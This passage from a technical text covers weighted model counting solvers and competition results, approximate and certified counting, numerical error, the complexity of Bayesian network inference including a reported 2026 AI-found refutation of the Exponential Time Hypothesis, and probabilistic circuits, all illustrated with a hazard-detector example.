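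The counter could also begin in the middle of the row, where fixing $W_{50}$ to either value splits the row into two independent pieces. Fichte explains that a SAT solver chooses variables that lead quickly to a contradiction, while a counter chooses ones that split the formula into independent parts. The counter can still use contradictions, deriving a new clause from each one to avoid similar dead ends later.

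Caches also use a lot of memory, and how much depends on how the counter represents each component. Cachet, an early counter, stored all of a component's clauses. D4, a more recent one, stores the component's variables and only those clauses that the current assignment has shortened, since the original formula determines the others. This works only within one formula, so *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (2026), which keeps the cache from one formula to the next, has to store full descriptions like Cachet's.

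### Solvers and competition results

SharpSAT-TD, GPMC and Ganak use search with caching and return only the count. The knowledge compilers c2d, D4 and ExactMC search in a similar way but also record the search as a circuit. Compiling takes too long to be worthwhile for a single count, but the circuit can then answer many queries, or the same query with new weights, without a new search.

DPMC uses dynamic programming. It divides the formula into small, overlapping groups of variables arranged in a tree, computes a table for each group and combines the tables. This is close to variable elimination, and its running time is likewise exponential in the treewidth and polynomial in the size of the formula. TensorOrder treats the clauses as arrays, with one index per variable, and sums over the indices they share. Beyersdorff, Giesen and colleagues (2026) compare proof systems that correspond to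 tensor methods with those for other counters, and prove exponential separations between them, so on some formulas the choice of method matters far more than the quality of the code.

An annual Model Counting Competition, which began in 2020, compares solvers on new sets of formulas. Fichte and Hecher (2025), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, report how many of 100 instances the main solvers completed in the weighted track, with a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory per instance:

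| Solver | Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharpSAT-TD | Search | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| D4 | Compilation | 80 | 66 | 67 |
| GPMC | Search | – | 68 | 62 |
| c2d | Compilation | 79 | 60 | – |
| ExactMC with the preprocessor Arjun | Compilation | – | – | 59 |
| DPMC | Dynamic programming | 46 | 43 | 25 |

The instances change every year, so the columns do not show that solvers are getting worse. SharpSAT-TD leads partly because it combines two of the methods, first computing a tree decomposition and then using it to guide the search.

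Soos and Meel (2025), in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter*, ran a new version of Ganak on 1,600 instances from past competitions. It counted 1,121 of them within an hour, compared with 1,032 for the previous best approach. Fichte's plot of the 2026 competition does not name the track, but it shows the solver coincount first, with 77 instances solved, followed by an approximate version of Ganak (68), D4 (63), the exact version of Ganak (62), Cara (59), GPMC (57) and Tididi (56).

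Size alone does not determine which formulas are hard. The largest instance solved in the unweighted track in the three years had 349,990 variables. In 2023, 90 of the track's 100 instances were each solved by at least one solver. Fichte and Hecher could compute an upper bound on the treewidth for 85 of these, which had a median of 3,754 variables and 18,764 clauses. The ten unsolved instances had a similar median of 3,834 variables, but their median treewidth bound was 172, compared with 67 for the 85 solved ones. Even a treewidth of 67 would be far too high for plain dynamic programming, since a table over 67 binary variables has more than 10²⁰ rows. Either the true treewidths are much lower than the bounds, or the solvers exploit structure that treewidth does not measure.

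These results are weaker evidence about probabilistic inference in practice, because the organisers received no new weighted instances in 2021, 2022 or 2023 and instead generated weights for existing unweighted formulas. An engineer with a large Bayesian network can use the results to choose which solvers to try, but not to predict whether any of them will finish.

### Approximate counting with a guarantee

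If exact counting takes too long, a solver can estimate the number of satisfying assignments from a small random portion of them. ApproxMC, a widely used approximate solver, does this by adding random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint picks some of the variables at random and requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true. On average, each constraint removes half of the remaining satisfying assignments. Once few enough are left, a SAT solver lists them, and ApproxMC multiplies their number by $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of constraints.

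The missed hazard has five satisfying assignments. Requiring an even number of $W_1$ and $W_2$ to be true keeps three of them, which doubles to an estimate of 6. Requiring an odd number keeps the other two, which gives an estimate of 4. Each estimate is off by one, but their average is the correct count of 5.

Larger samples are more accurate. With suitably random constraints, the variance of the number of surviving assignments is at most its mean. If about 100 survive on average, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than a factor of 1.8 to about 5%. The solver repeats the procedure with fresh constraints and takes the median, which is off by that much only if at least half the runs are. With nine runs, the chance of this is below one in 25,000. In general, for a true count $c$, the user chooses $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the estimate $\hat c$ satisfies

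$$\Pr\left[\frac{c}{1+\varepsilon} \le \hat c \le (1+\varepsilon)\, c\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

To handle weights, the engineer must first convert them into numbers of assignments. To give $x$ a probability of 1/4, one can add two new variables and require $x$ to be true exactly when both are true. One of their four settings then makes $x$ true. Ten new variables give a probability of 1/1024, close to the power failure's 0.001.

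This guarantee bounds the error in both directions, unlike the bounds from variational inference, so it can support a safety claim. Suppose the estimate for the missed hazard is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, the value that the competition uses for approximate solvers. Then, with confidence $1 - \delta$, the probability of a miss is at most 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is below a limit of 10⁻⁴. Simulation needs more runs as the event becomes rarer, but this method does not, because the SAT solver searches for satisfying assignments directly. However, each search can be very hard, particularly with parity constraints, which ApproxMC handles using a SAT solver with built-in Gaussian elimination.

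Estimating a conditional probability requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ because it is a ratio of two counts. If each count can be off by a factor of 1.8, the ratio can be off by a factor of 3.24, so the true value behind an estimate of 0.286 could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.93.

### Checking an exact count

Exact counters can also return wrong answers. Ganak saves memory by storing short hashes of components in its cache, and if two different components have the same hash, it may reuse the wrong count. According to the documentation of meelgroup's *GANAK*, the count is therefore guaranteed to be correct only with confidence at least $1 - \delta$. This risk is less worrying than a bug because it is known and adjustable.

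The Model Counting Competition catches some bugs. In 2021, for example, the organisers excluded one of SharpSAT-TD's weighted counts as wrong. But their reference answers come from the previous year's best counters, so a mistake that several solvers share could go undetected. If none of those counters can finish an instance, the organisers score any answer to it as solved.

A model count is harder to check than a satisfying assignment, which anyone can substitute into the formula, because the number alone doesn't show whether the solver skipped a branch. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) address this with CPOG, a system that generates a proof that the circuit D4 produces is equivalent to the original formula. CPOG was the first formally verified toolchain for both weighted and unweighted counting.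 They wrote its checker in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and used Lean to prove the method sound.

For the missed hazard, the circuit could be

$$H \wedge \big(F \vee (\neg F \wedge \neg W_1 \wedge \neg W_2)\big).$$

The checker must verify that the same assignments satisfy the formula and the circuit, that parts joined by "and" share no variables, and that parts joined by "or" are never true together. Without $\neg F$, the circuit would still be logically equivalent to the formula but would fail the last check. Adding and multiplying its weights would give 0.01 × (0.001 + 0.0025) = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the assignment with a power failure and two faulty detectors.

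CPOG also shows why certificate checkers need checking. It comes with a verified checker and a fast, unverified one. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, found that the fast checker reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates. A one-line code change fixed the error. They also found that the verified checker's proof depended on two unproved lemmas, and they removed that dependence.

Fichte and Szeider's tool turns a certificate into a Lean theorem stating that a formula has exactly $N$ satisfying assignments. It did this for 96 of 180 formulas from the 2022 competition, and its checks took about a quarter as long as those of CPOG's verified checker. They also used it to prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8 (8 × 8 grids in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once). The certificates for this proof take up about eight terabytes.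 These theorems concern unweighted counts and still rely on Lean's compiler and runtime being correct.

More solvers may come to produce certificates. *Proof Systems That Tightly Characterise Model Counting Algorithms* (Beyersdorff, Hoffmann and Kasche, 2026) shows that two existing proof systems are equivalent, after moderate changes, and closely match what state-of-the-art counters do. A system called ApproxMCCert provides certificates for approximate counts.

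All these certificates take the formula as given. To get a theorem about Latin squares, the user must separately prove that the satisfying assignments correspond one to one to Latin squares. Such a proof is possible for a mathematical object, but no proof assistant can check that a formula describes a safety system's real detectors and their power supply.

### Rounding errors

Evaluating a correct circuit can still give a wrong number if the arithmetic has too little range. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers much below 10⁻³⁰⁸, and the product of thousands of weights can easily be smaller. In *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, Bryant (2025) evaluated 1,000 combinations of competition formulas and non-negative weights. In double precision, 419 overflowed to infinity and 209 underflowed to zero. Underflow is the more dangerous failure in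 a safety calculation because it would give a possible accident a probability of zero.

Bryant fixes this by storing the exponent in a separate 64-bit number, which removed all 628 failures and made the calculation take only 1.07 times as long.

Ordinary rounding matters much less than one might expect, at least if no weight is negative. Let $u$ be the largest relative error from rounding a number once, about 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. When two non-negative numbers are added, the relative error of the sum is at most the larger of their relative errors, plus $u$. When they are multiplied, it is at most the sum of their errors, plus $2u$. Multiplication could therefore make errors pile up, but the factors in these circuits never share variables, so the total grows only with the number of variables. Bryant proves that for $n$ variables, the relative error is at most

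$$(4n - 2)\,u$$

for the kind of circuit that D4 produces, as long as $n$ is not extremely large. With the four variables of the missed hazard, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If a variable's weights do not add up to 1, they need rescaling, which raises the error bound to roughly $7nu$. For ten million variables, more than any formula in the 2024 weighted competition had, this bound still guarantees about eight correct digits, even after billions of operations. The competition has recently accepted errors of up to 0.1%.

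Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as an exact fraction, but it took 52 times as long as Bryant's extended format on the cases it completed and ran out of memory on 50 of the 1,000. There is rarely a reason to use it for probabilities.

But some encodings use negative weights, and then rounding can make the answer badly wrong. In double precision, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because 1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰. For such cases Bryant uses interval arithmetic, which computes lower and upper bounds for every intermediate result. If the final interval is too wide, the program increases the precision, and if that does not help, it switches to rational arithmetic. Bryant also constructs a family of formulas that require rational arithmetic because no fixed precision is enough.

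## The worst-case cost of exact inference

Some of the competition formulas were too hard for all of the solvers, and better engineering will probably not make every such case solvable. Exact inference is at least as hard as every problem in a class of counting problems, and researchers doubt that any algorithm can always solve those quickly.

### Why exact inference is hard

NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check, such as whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, where the task is to count the proposed solutions that pass the check. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-hard.

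Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. In the tunnel example, assuming that all the detectors work satisfies every clause. Counting the solutions was also easy, but only because the detectors stood in a row. If they are spread around a building, with an arbitrary pattern of neighbours, counting the assignments that leave no gap is #P-hard.

A short construction shows that inference in Bayesian networks is at least as hard as counting. Take a formula with $n$ variables and at most three literals per clause. Give each variable a node with no parents and a probability of 1/2. Add a node for each clause that is true exactly when the clause holds, then a chain of "and" nodes that brings in the clauses one at a time. The last node in the chain, $A$, is true exactly when the whole formula is, so

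$$P(A = 1) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

Five of the 16 possible assignments satisfy the formula for the missed hazard. With every weight set to 1/2, exact inference returns 5/16, and multiplying by 16 gives the number of satisfying assignments. No table in the network has more than 16 entries, so the network is not much larger than the formula. An algorithm that could do exact inference on every network in polynomial time could therefore also count the satisfying assignments of every such formula in polynomial time.

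*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) credits Cooper (1990) with the first proof that inference is NP-hard, and Roth (1996) with the #P result. NP-hardness follows from the same construction, because $P(A = 1)$ is above zero exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

A safety claim usually depends only on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the probability of a missed hazard is below 10⁻⁴, but answering it is no easier in the worst case. The count lies between 0 and $2^n$, so an algorithm that answered such threshold questions could find the exact count by binary search in $n + 1$ questions. The threshold version is complete for the class PP, as Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009) note in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference*.

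### Approximation is hard too

Sampling can estimate any unconditional probability to within 0.01, however many variables the model has. But in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks is NP-hard*, Dagum and Luby (1993) proved that approximating conditional probabilities to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard. No randomised algorithm can do this quickly either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. In the worst case, it is therefore hard to do better than answering "1/2" to every question, which is never wrong by more than 1/2.

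We can see why by adding a node $B$ to the network above, with no parents and a probability of $4^{-n}$, and observing that at least one of $A$ and $B$ is true. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, $A$ has a probability of at least $2^{-n}$, far above $B$'s, so $A$ is almost certainly true. If it has none, $A$ is certainly false. In the missed hazard example, $B$ has a probability of 1/256 and the conditional probability of $A$ is about 0.99. Adding the clause $\neg H$ makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the conditional probability drops to 0. Even a crude estimate of this probability would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable. A sampler fails on a large formula with few solutions because it would almost never produce a sample that matches the observation.

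Estimating a probability with bounded *relative* error is NP-hard, even when the probability is unconditional. An estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count is zero exactly when the count is zero, so computing one decides whether the formula is satisfiable. ApproxMC gives this kind of guarantee, but its calls to a SAT solver can take exponential time. Approximation still has an advantage in theory, because ApproxMC needs only a polynomial number of solver calls and no known method counts exactly with so few.

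### Treewidth

These results concern the worst case over all networks. Many networks are much easier than that, and treewidth identifies a large class of them. To find the treewidth of a Bayesian network, first link any two variables that are parents of the same variable, then ignore the direction of the arrows. The result is the *moralised* graph. Next, arrange overlapping groups of variables, called bags, in a tree so that

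- every variable is in some bag
- any two linked variables share at least one bag
- the bags that contain any given variable form a connected part of the tree.

The width of this arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth $w$ is the smallest width that any arrangement achieves. With $n$ variables of at most $d$ values each, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to

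$$n\, d^{\,w+1}.$$

The two-detector network needs two bags, $\{H, F, D_1\}$ and $\{H, F, D_2\}$, so its treewidth is 2. Each additional detector adds a bag of the same size, so the treewidth stays at 2. But a square grid of binary variables with 30 on each side has a treewidth of 30, and each of its largest tables has about two billion entries. With 100 on each side, each of the largest tables would have more than 10³⁰ entries.

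The treewidth also depends on how an engineer writes the model. Suppose ten detectors share a power supply, and a new variable records whether all of them are silent. If that variable has all ten detectors as parents, moralising links them all to each other, and the treewidth rises to 11. With 50 detectors it would be 51, which would require far too large a table. The engineer can get exactly the same probabilities from a chain of variables that brings in one detector at a time, each recording whether all the detectors so far have been silent. The treewidth is then at most 4 for any number of detectors.

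### Is low treewidth necessary?

Low treewidth is enough to make inference fast, but other features of a graph might be too. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) looked for such features in undirected models with binary variables. They asked how hard inference is on the *easiest* graphs of each treewidth when an algorithm must work for any numbers in the tables.

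Their proof relies on the fact that every graph of sufficiently high treewidth can be reduced to a large grid by deleting nodes and links and merging linked nodes. Choosing the right tables has the same effect as these operations. A table of 1s removes a link, and a table with 1 where two variables agree and 0 where they differ merges them. A fast algorithm for any family of high-treewidth graphs would therefore also work on grids, and through them on every graph that can be drawn on a page without crossing links, where inference is NP-hard.

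Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that no choice of graphs allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. Networks with growing treewidth can still be tractable. If the treewidth is only $\log_2 n$, for example, a table over binary variables has about $2n$ entries. The result assumes that NP problems do not have polynomial-size circuits, a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It also assumed that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid grows only polynomially with the size of the grid, which Chekuri and Chuzhoy have since proved.

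Kwisthout and colleagues proved a sharper bound for Bayesian networks, but under a stronger assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case for some constant $c > 0$. If ETH were true, no algorithm could handle every Bayesian network $B$ in time

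$$f(G) \cdot \lVert B \rVert^{\,o(w / \log w)},$$

where $\lVert B \rVert$ is the number of bits needed to write the network down, $G$ is its moralised graph, $f$ is any computable function, and $o(w/\log w)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than $w/\log w$. Known algorithms have an exponent proportional to $w$, so they would be close to optimal.

The proof turns constraint problems into networks and raises the treewidth by at most three. The constraints must all be combined into one "and". The proof does this with small "and" nodes along the tree of bags, which avoids the kind of jump in treewidth seen in the detector example, from 2 to 11.

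The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The factor $f(G)$ can be as large as $2^n$, which is enough to try every assignment of $n$ binary variables, so the bound restricts algorithms only when variables can take many values. It also does not rule out algorithms that exploit special features of particular networks. The broader conclusion, that no polynomial-time algorithm works on all networks, follows from Cooper's result and P ≠ NP alone.

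### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH is false. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes it. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies have machine-checked proofs in Lean. For any fixed clause length, the algorithms run in time

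$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is $n$ divided by a factor that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below $cn$ for every constant $c > 0$. But the factor grows extremely slowly. Ignoring the hidden constant, it is about 1.4 for a million variables and 2.6 for $10^{80}$ variables.

Both algorithms count satisfying assignments, so they bear directly on exact inference. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with an example that amounts to a tunnel of three detectors:

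$$(W_1 \vee W_2) \wedge (W_2 \vee W_3).$$

Five assignments satisfy this formula. The clauses share $W_2$, so a counting algorithm cannot treat them separately. The method replaces $W_2$ in the second clause with the blend $(1-T)\,W_2 + T\,W_3$, where $T$ is an adjustable number. It scores each clause with a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it fails. It then multiplies the scores and adds the products over all eight assignments. The total is $5 - 2T$.

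At $T = 1$, the second clause contains only $W_3$, and the formula splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total changes with $T$ at a rate of −2, so at $T = 0$ it is 5, the true count. For a large formula, the algorithm chooses several values of $T$ at which the formula almost splits, computes the total and its rates of change there, and reconstructs the polynomial. Most of the difficulty is in computing those rates of change efficiently.

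*Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) shows that both companies' techniques also work for weighted sums in which each term is a product of entries from small tables of integers. Exact inference on a Bayesian network reduces to such sums if the variables are binary, each has a limited number of parents, and the probabilities are fractions over a common denominator. Inference on these networks therefore takes at most $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, even if their treewidth is proportional to $n$. Before October, the best general bound for them was exponential in $n$.

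### Which lower bounds survive

If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) were false, exact inference would still be #P-hard and Dagum and Luby's result would still hold, because neither depends on ETH. A subexponential algorithm can be far from polynomial. The main theorem of Chandrasekaran and colleagues would also be unaffected, though some sharper versions of it assume ETH. The lower bounds on circuit size that researchers have proved without any such hypothesis would hold too.

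Results that did assume ETH are now unproven, but they may still be true. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, makes this point and adds that the new algorithms give no new results for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

Many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 that no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of every formula of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are not nearly fast enough to refute this. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert old proofs. If a proof turns a 3-SAT formula into an instance of another problem of about the same size $N$, ETH ruled out algorithms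 that take $2^{o(N)}$ steps, and SH still rules out those that take $2^{N^{1-\varepsilon}}$.

The network built from a formula at the start of this section has at most twice as many nodes as the formula has variables and clauses, and its treewidth $w$ cannot exceed its number of nodes. Therefore, under SH, no algorithm can do inference on every network in time $2^{w^{1-\varepsilon}}$ times a polynomial. Variable elimination takes time about $2^w$ on binary variables, so little room for improvement remains.

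This approach does not recover the theorem of Kwisthout and colleagues. The theorem relies on a proof by Marx that packs many binary variables into one variable with many values, such as ten into a variable with 1,024. A faster inference algorithm would then give a 3-SAT algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps. That would have contradicted ETH, but such algorithms now exist, and SH allows them.

Other assumptions can replace ETH here. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under $FPT \neq W[1]$*, discusses the $k \times k$ Clique Hypothesis, which concerns the search for $k$ mutually linked vertices in a grid, one from each row. The hypothesis implies that finding $k$ mutually linked vertices among $n$ takes more than $F(k)\, n^{o(k)}$ steps for every computable function $F$. One can write this second search as a network with a variable for each of the $k$ vertices, and the reduction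 of Kwisthout and colleagues keeps the network's treewidth at or below $k + 2$. This recovers their bound without the logarithm in the exponent.

It is less clear how much confidence these replacements deserve. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether an equivalent form of SH is reasonable. Few theorists expected ETH to fail.

### No gain at practical sizes

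Several researchers have estimated how large a formula must be before the new algorithms become useful. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates the size below which OpenAI's two algorithms try every assignment. Dias and Lima ask at what size the running time OpenAI proved falls below that of trying every assignment. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier ones and improves it.

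| Algorithm | Estimate by | No gain below about |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | Szeider | $2^{10^{10}}$ variables |
| OpenAI, appendix | Szeider | $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, appendix, limited number of clauses per variable | Dias and Lima | $2^{10^9}$ variables and clauses |
| Anthropic, one clause per variable | Majdoddin | $2^{33858}$ clauses, or $2^{420}$ with the improvements |
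| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | Majdoddin | $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables, or $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ with the improvements |

The smallest of these numbers, $2^{420}$, is about 10¹²⁶, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Better constants alone will not reduce these numbers to a practical size. Majdoddin estimates that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can produce a gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

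Practical counters such as D4 and SharpSAT-TD are therefore unaffected. They never depended on ETH, and they run as fast as they did before October.

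## Probabilistic circuits and the properties that make queries fast

Exact inference is hard in the worst case, but an engineer can choose a model for which the important queries are easy. A probabilistic circuit is a graph of additions and multiplications that computes a joint probability. Four properties of the graph determine which queries are fast: decomposability, determinism, smoothness and structured decomposability.

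### Nodes, scopes and the missed hazard

A circuit has three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable. A product node multiplies the values of its inputs, and a sum node takes a weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights. The scope of a node is the set of variables it depends on, so the scope of a sum or product node is the union of its inputs' scopes. The size of a circuit is its number of edges.

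The missed hazard becomes the circuit

$$H \times \big(F + \neg F \times \neg W_1 \times \neg W_2\big),$$

where $W_i$ again means that detector $i$ would catch a hazard if it had power. We evaluate it from the inputs upwards. The inner product is 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0024975. Adding 0.001 for the power failure gives 0.0034975, and multiplying by 0.01 for the hazard gives 3.4975 × 10⁻⁵.

Both product nodes are *decomposable*, meaning their inputs share no variables. The sum node is *deterministic*, meaning at most one of its inputs is non-zero for any complete assignment, because one input requires a power failure and the other requires the power to be on. Determinism makes it safe to replace "or" with a plus sign. Without $\neg F$, the bracket would double-count, as described earlier, and come to 0.0035 instead of 0.0034975. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den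 Broeck and colleagues, 2024) gives an even smaller example. The formula "$X$ or $X$" means the same as $X$, but replacing "or" with a plus sign gives $X + X$, which is 2 when $X$ is true.

A sum node is *smooth* if all its inputs have the same scope. Ours is not, because the scope of $F$ leaves out the detector variables $W_1$ and $W_2$. To smooth it, we multiply $F$ by $(W_1 + \neg W_1)(W_2 + \neg W_2)$. Each bracket equals 0.95 + 0.05 = 1, so the probability of a miss stays the same. But if we set every weight to 1 to count satisfying assignments, the original circuit returns 1 + 1 = 2, while the smoothed one returns the correct count, 4 + 1 = 5. Smoothing takes at most quadratic time (Darwiche, 2022, *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*).

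### What lies behind a missed hazard

One upward pass through the circuit gives the probability of a miss. One backward pass then gives the probability of every possible cause. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, does this by computing the derivative of the circuit's output with respect to every node, as backpropagation does in a neural network:

1. The output node has derivative 1.
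2. A sum node passes its derivative to each input, multiplied by that input's weight.
3. A product node passes its derivative to each input, multiplied by the values of the other inputs.
4. A node that feeds several others adds up what it receives.

In the smoothed circuit, the top product passes 0.01 to the sum node, which passes it on to the product containing $F$. The other inputs of that product both equal 1, so $F$ receives 0.01. Multiplying this derivative by the value of $F$ gives the total probability of the missed hazards in which the power had failed, 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. Dividing by the probability of a miss gives 0.286. In general, if $f$ is the circuit's output and $w(\ell)$ the value of the literal $\ell$,

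$$P(\ell \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{w(\ell)}{f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w(\ell)}.$$

The same pass fills in the whole table (the second detector has the same numbers as the first):

| Input | Value | Derivative | Probability given a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H$ | 0.01 | 0.0034975 | 100% |
| $F$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 28.6% |
| $\neg F$ | 0.999 | 0.000025 | 71.4% |
| $W_1$ | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 27.2% |
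| $\neg W_1$ | 0.05 | 0.0005095 | 72.8% |

The row for $W_1$ shows why the circuit had to be smooth. $W_1$ does not appear in the original circuit, so a backward pass through that circuit would miss every case in which detector 1 was in working order but had no power.

The derivatives also show which parameters most affect the probability of a miss. If the power failure rate rises, the probability that the power is on must fall by the same amount, so the net effect on the probability of a miss is 0.01 − 0.000025 = 0.009975 per unit increase in the rate. For detector 1's fault rate, the net effect is 0.0005095 − 0.00001 = 0.0004995. An error in the power failure rate therefore changes the probability of a miss about 20 times as much as an equal error in one detector's fault rate. Darwiche also shows how to find the change in a parameter that would reverse a diagnosis. Here, a power failure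 becomes the more likely explanation for a miss once its rate exceeds about 0.0025.

### Why any marginal takes one pass

The circuit so far describes a single event. A circuit for the whole joint distribution can answer questions about any event that fixes some variables and leaves the others open. In terms of the original variables $D_1$ and $D_2$, which record whether each detector catches a hazard, it is

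$$
\begin{aligned}
p = {} & 0.99\,[H{=}0]\; p(F)\,[D_1{=}0]\,[D_2{=}0] \\
& + 0.01\,[H{=}1]\,\big(0.001\,[F{=}1]\,[D_1{=}0]\,[D_2{=}0] + 0.999\,[F{=}0]\; b(D_1)\, b(D_2)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The distribution $b$ assigns probability 0.95 to a catch and 0.05 to a miss.

To sum out a variable, we replace each of its input nodes with that node's total over all the variable's values, which is 1 for a normalised distribution. A short proof shows that this is correct in any smooth and decomposable circuit. Let $y$ be the variables we keep and $z$ those we sum out. At a sum node with inputs $N_i$ and weights $\theta_i$, the order of the sums does not matter:

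$$\sum_z \sum_i \theta_i N_i(y, z) = \sum_i \theta_i \sum_z N_i(y, z).$$

Smoothness guarantees that every input depends on the same part of $z$, so that no input needs an extra factor for a variable it lacks. At a product node, decomposability divides the variables into separate groups, and the sum splits:

$$\sum_{z_1, z_2} N_1(y_1, z_1)\, N_2(y_2, z_2) = \Big(\sum_{z_1} N_1(y_1, z_1)\Big)\Big(\sum_{z_2} N_2(y_2, z_2)\Big).$$

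In both cases the sum moves from a node to its inputs, and repeating this step moves it down to the input nodes. The calculation uses each edge once, so its time is linear in the size of the circuit. The same argument works for continuous variables, with integrals in place of sums.

For example, to find the probability that detector 1 misses a hazard, we set $H = 1$ and $D_1 = 0$ and sum out $F$ and $D_2$. The first line becomes zero and the second gives 0.01 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 5.095 × 10⁻⁴, as before.

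A conditional probability takes two such passes. Peharz shows that one can also build a circuit for the conditional distribution by multiplying each weight at a sum node by the probability that its input assigns to the observation, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. After a missed hazard, the weights 0.001 and 0.999 become 0.286 and 0.714. Means and covariances take a single pass, with vectors or matrices in place of numbers.

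Without decomposability, these methods fail. The Bayesian network for the two detectors is a product of four tables, and we could build a circuit that writes each table as a sum of its entries and multiplies the four sums. This circuit gives the right probability for every complete assignment. But if we try to sum out all the variables in one pass, the total is 16 instead of 1, because each detector's table has a separate distribution for each of the four combinations of hazard and power and so sums to 4. Darwiche describes this as the difference between looking up values and reasoning about them.

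Decomposable circuits can represent dependent variables, so they can avoid the error that the independence assumption caused earlier. Each product node treats its inputs as independent, but a sum node can mix several such products. In the circuit above, the detectors are independent only once we know that there is a hazard and whether the power is on, and mixing the two power cases restores the dependence between them.

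### Most probable explanations

A single pass can also find the most probable explanation if the circuit is deterministic as well as decomposable. At most one input of each sum node is then non-zero, so the sum equals the maximum of its weighted inputs, and we can replace every sum with a maximum. Maximising a product of terms with no shared variables means maximising each term separately. For the missed hazard,

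$$0.01 \times \max\big(0.001 \times 0.95 \times 0.95,\; 0.999 \times 0.05 \times 0.05\big) = 2.4975 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Tracing the winning choices back down gives the explanation: the power was on and both detectors were faulty.

On a circuit that is not deterministic, the maximising pass can choose the wrong assignment. Suppose a machine has a fault in part A, B or C, and there are two equally common types of machine. In the first type, the fault is in A with probability 0.6 and in C with probability 0.4. In the second, it is in B with probability 0.6 and in C with probability 0.4. If we don't know the type, C is the most likely location, with probability 0.4. But the maximising pass compares 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C from each type without adding the two values for C, so it never picks C. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) notes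 that maximisation is NP-complete without determinism. Darwiche recounts that some early work on learned circuits missed this and used the fast algorithm anyway.

### A hidden Markov model as a circuit

Suppose a technician sends a test signal to one detector every day. The power is off on the first day with probability 0.001. If it is on one day, it is off the next with probability 0.001, and if it is off, it stays off with probability 0.5. The detector responds with probability 0.95 when it has power and never otherwise. This is a hidden Markov model (HMM) because the technician sees the responses $x_1, \dots, x_T$ but not the state of the power.

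Let $N_t(k)$ be the probability of the responses from day $t$ onwards if the state on day $t$ is $k$. If $a_{kj}$ is the probability of moving from state $k$ to state $j$, and $\pi_k$ that of starting in state $k$, then

$$N_t(k) = p(x_t \mid k) \sum_j a_{kj}\, N_{t+1}(j), \qquad p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \sum_k \pi_k N_1(k),$$

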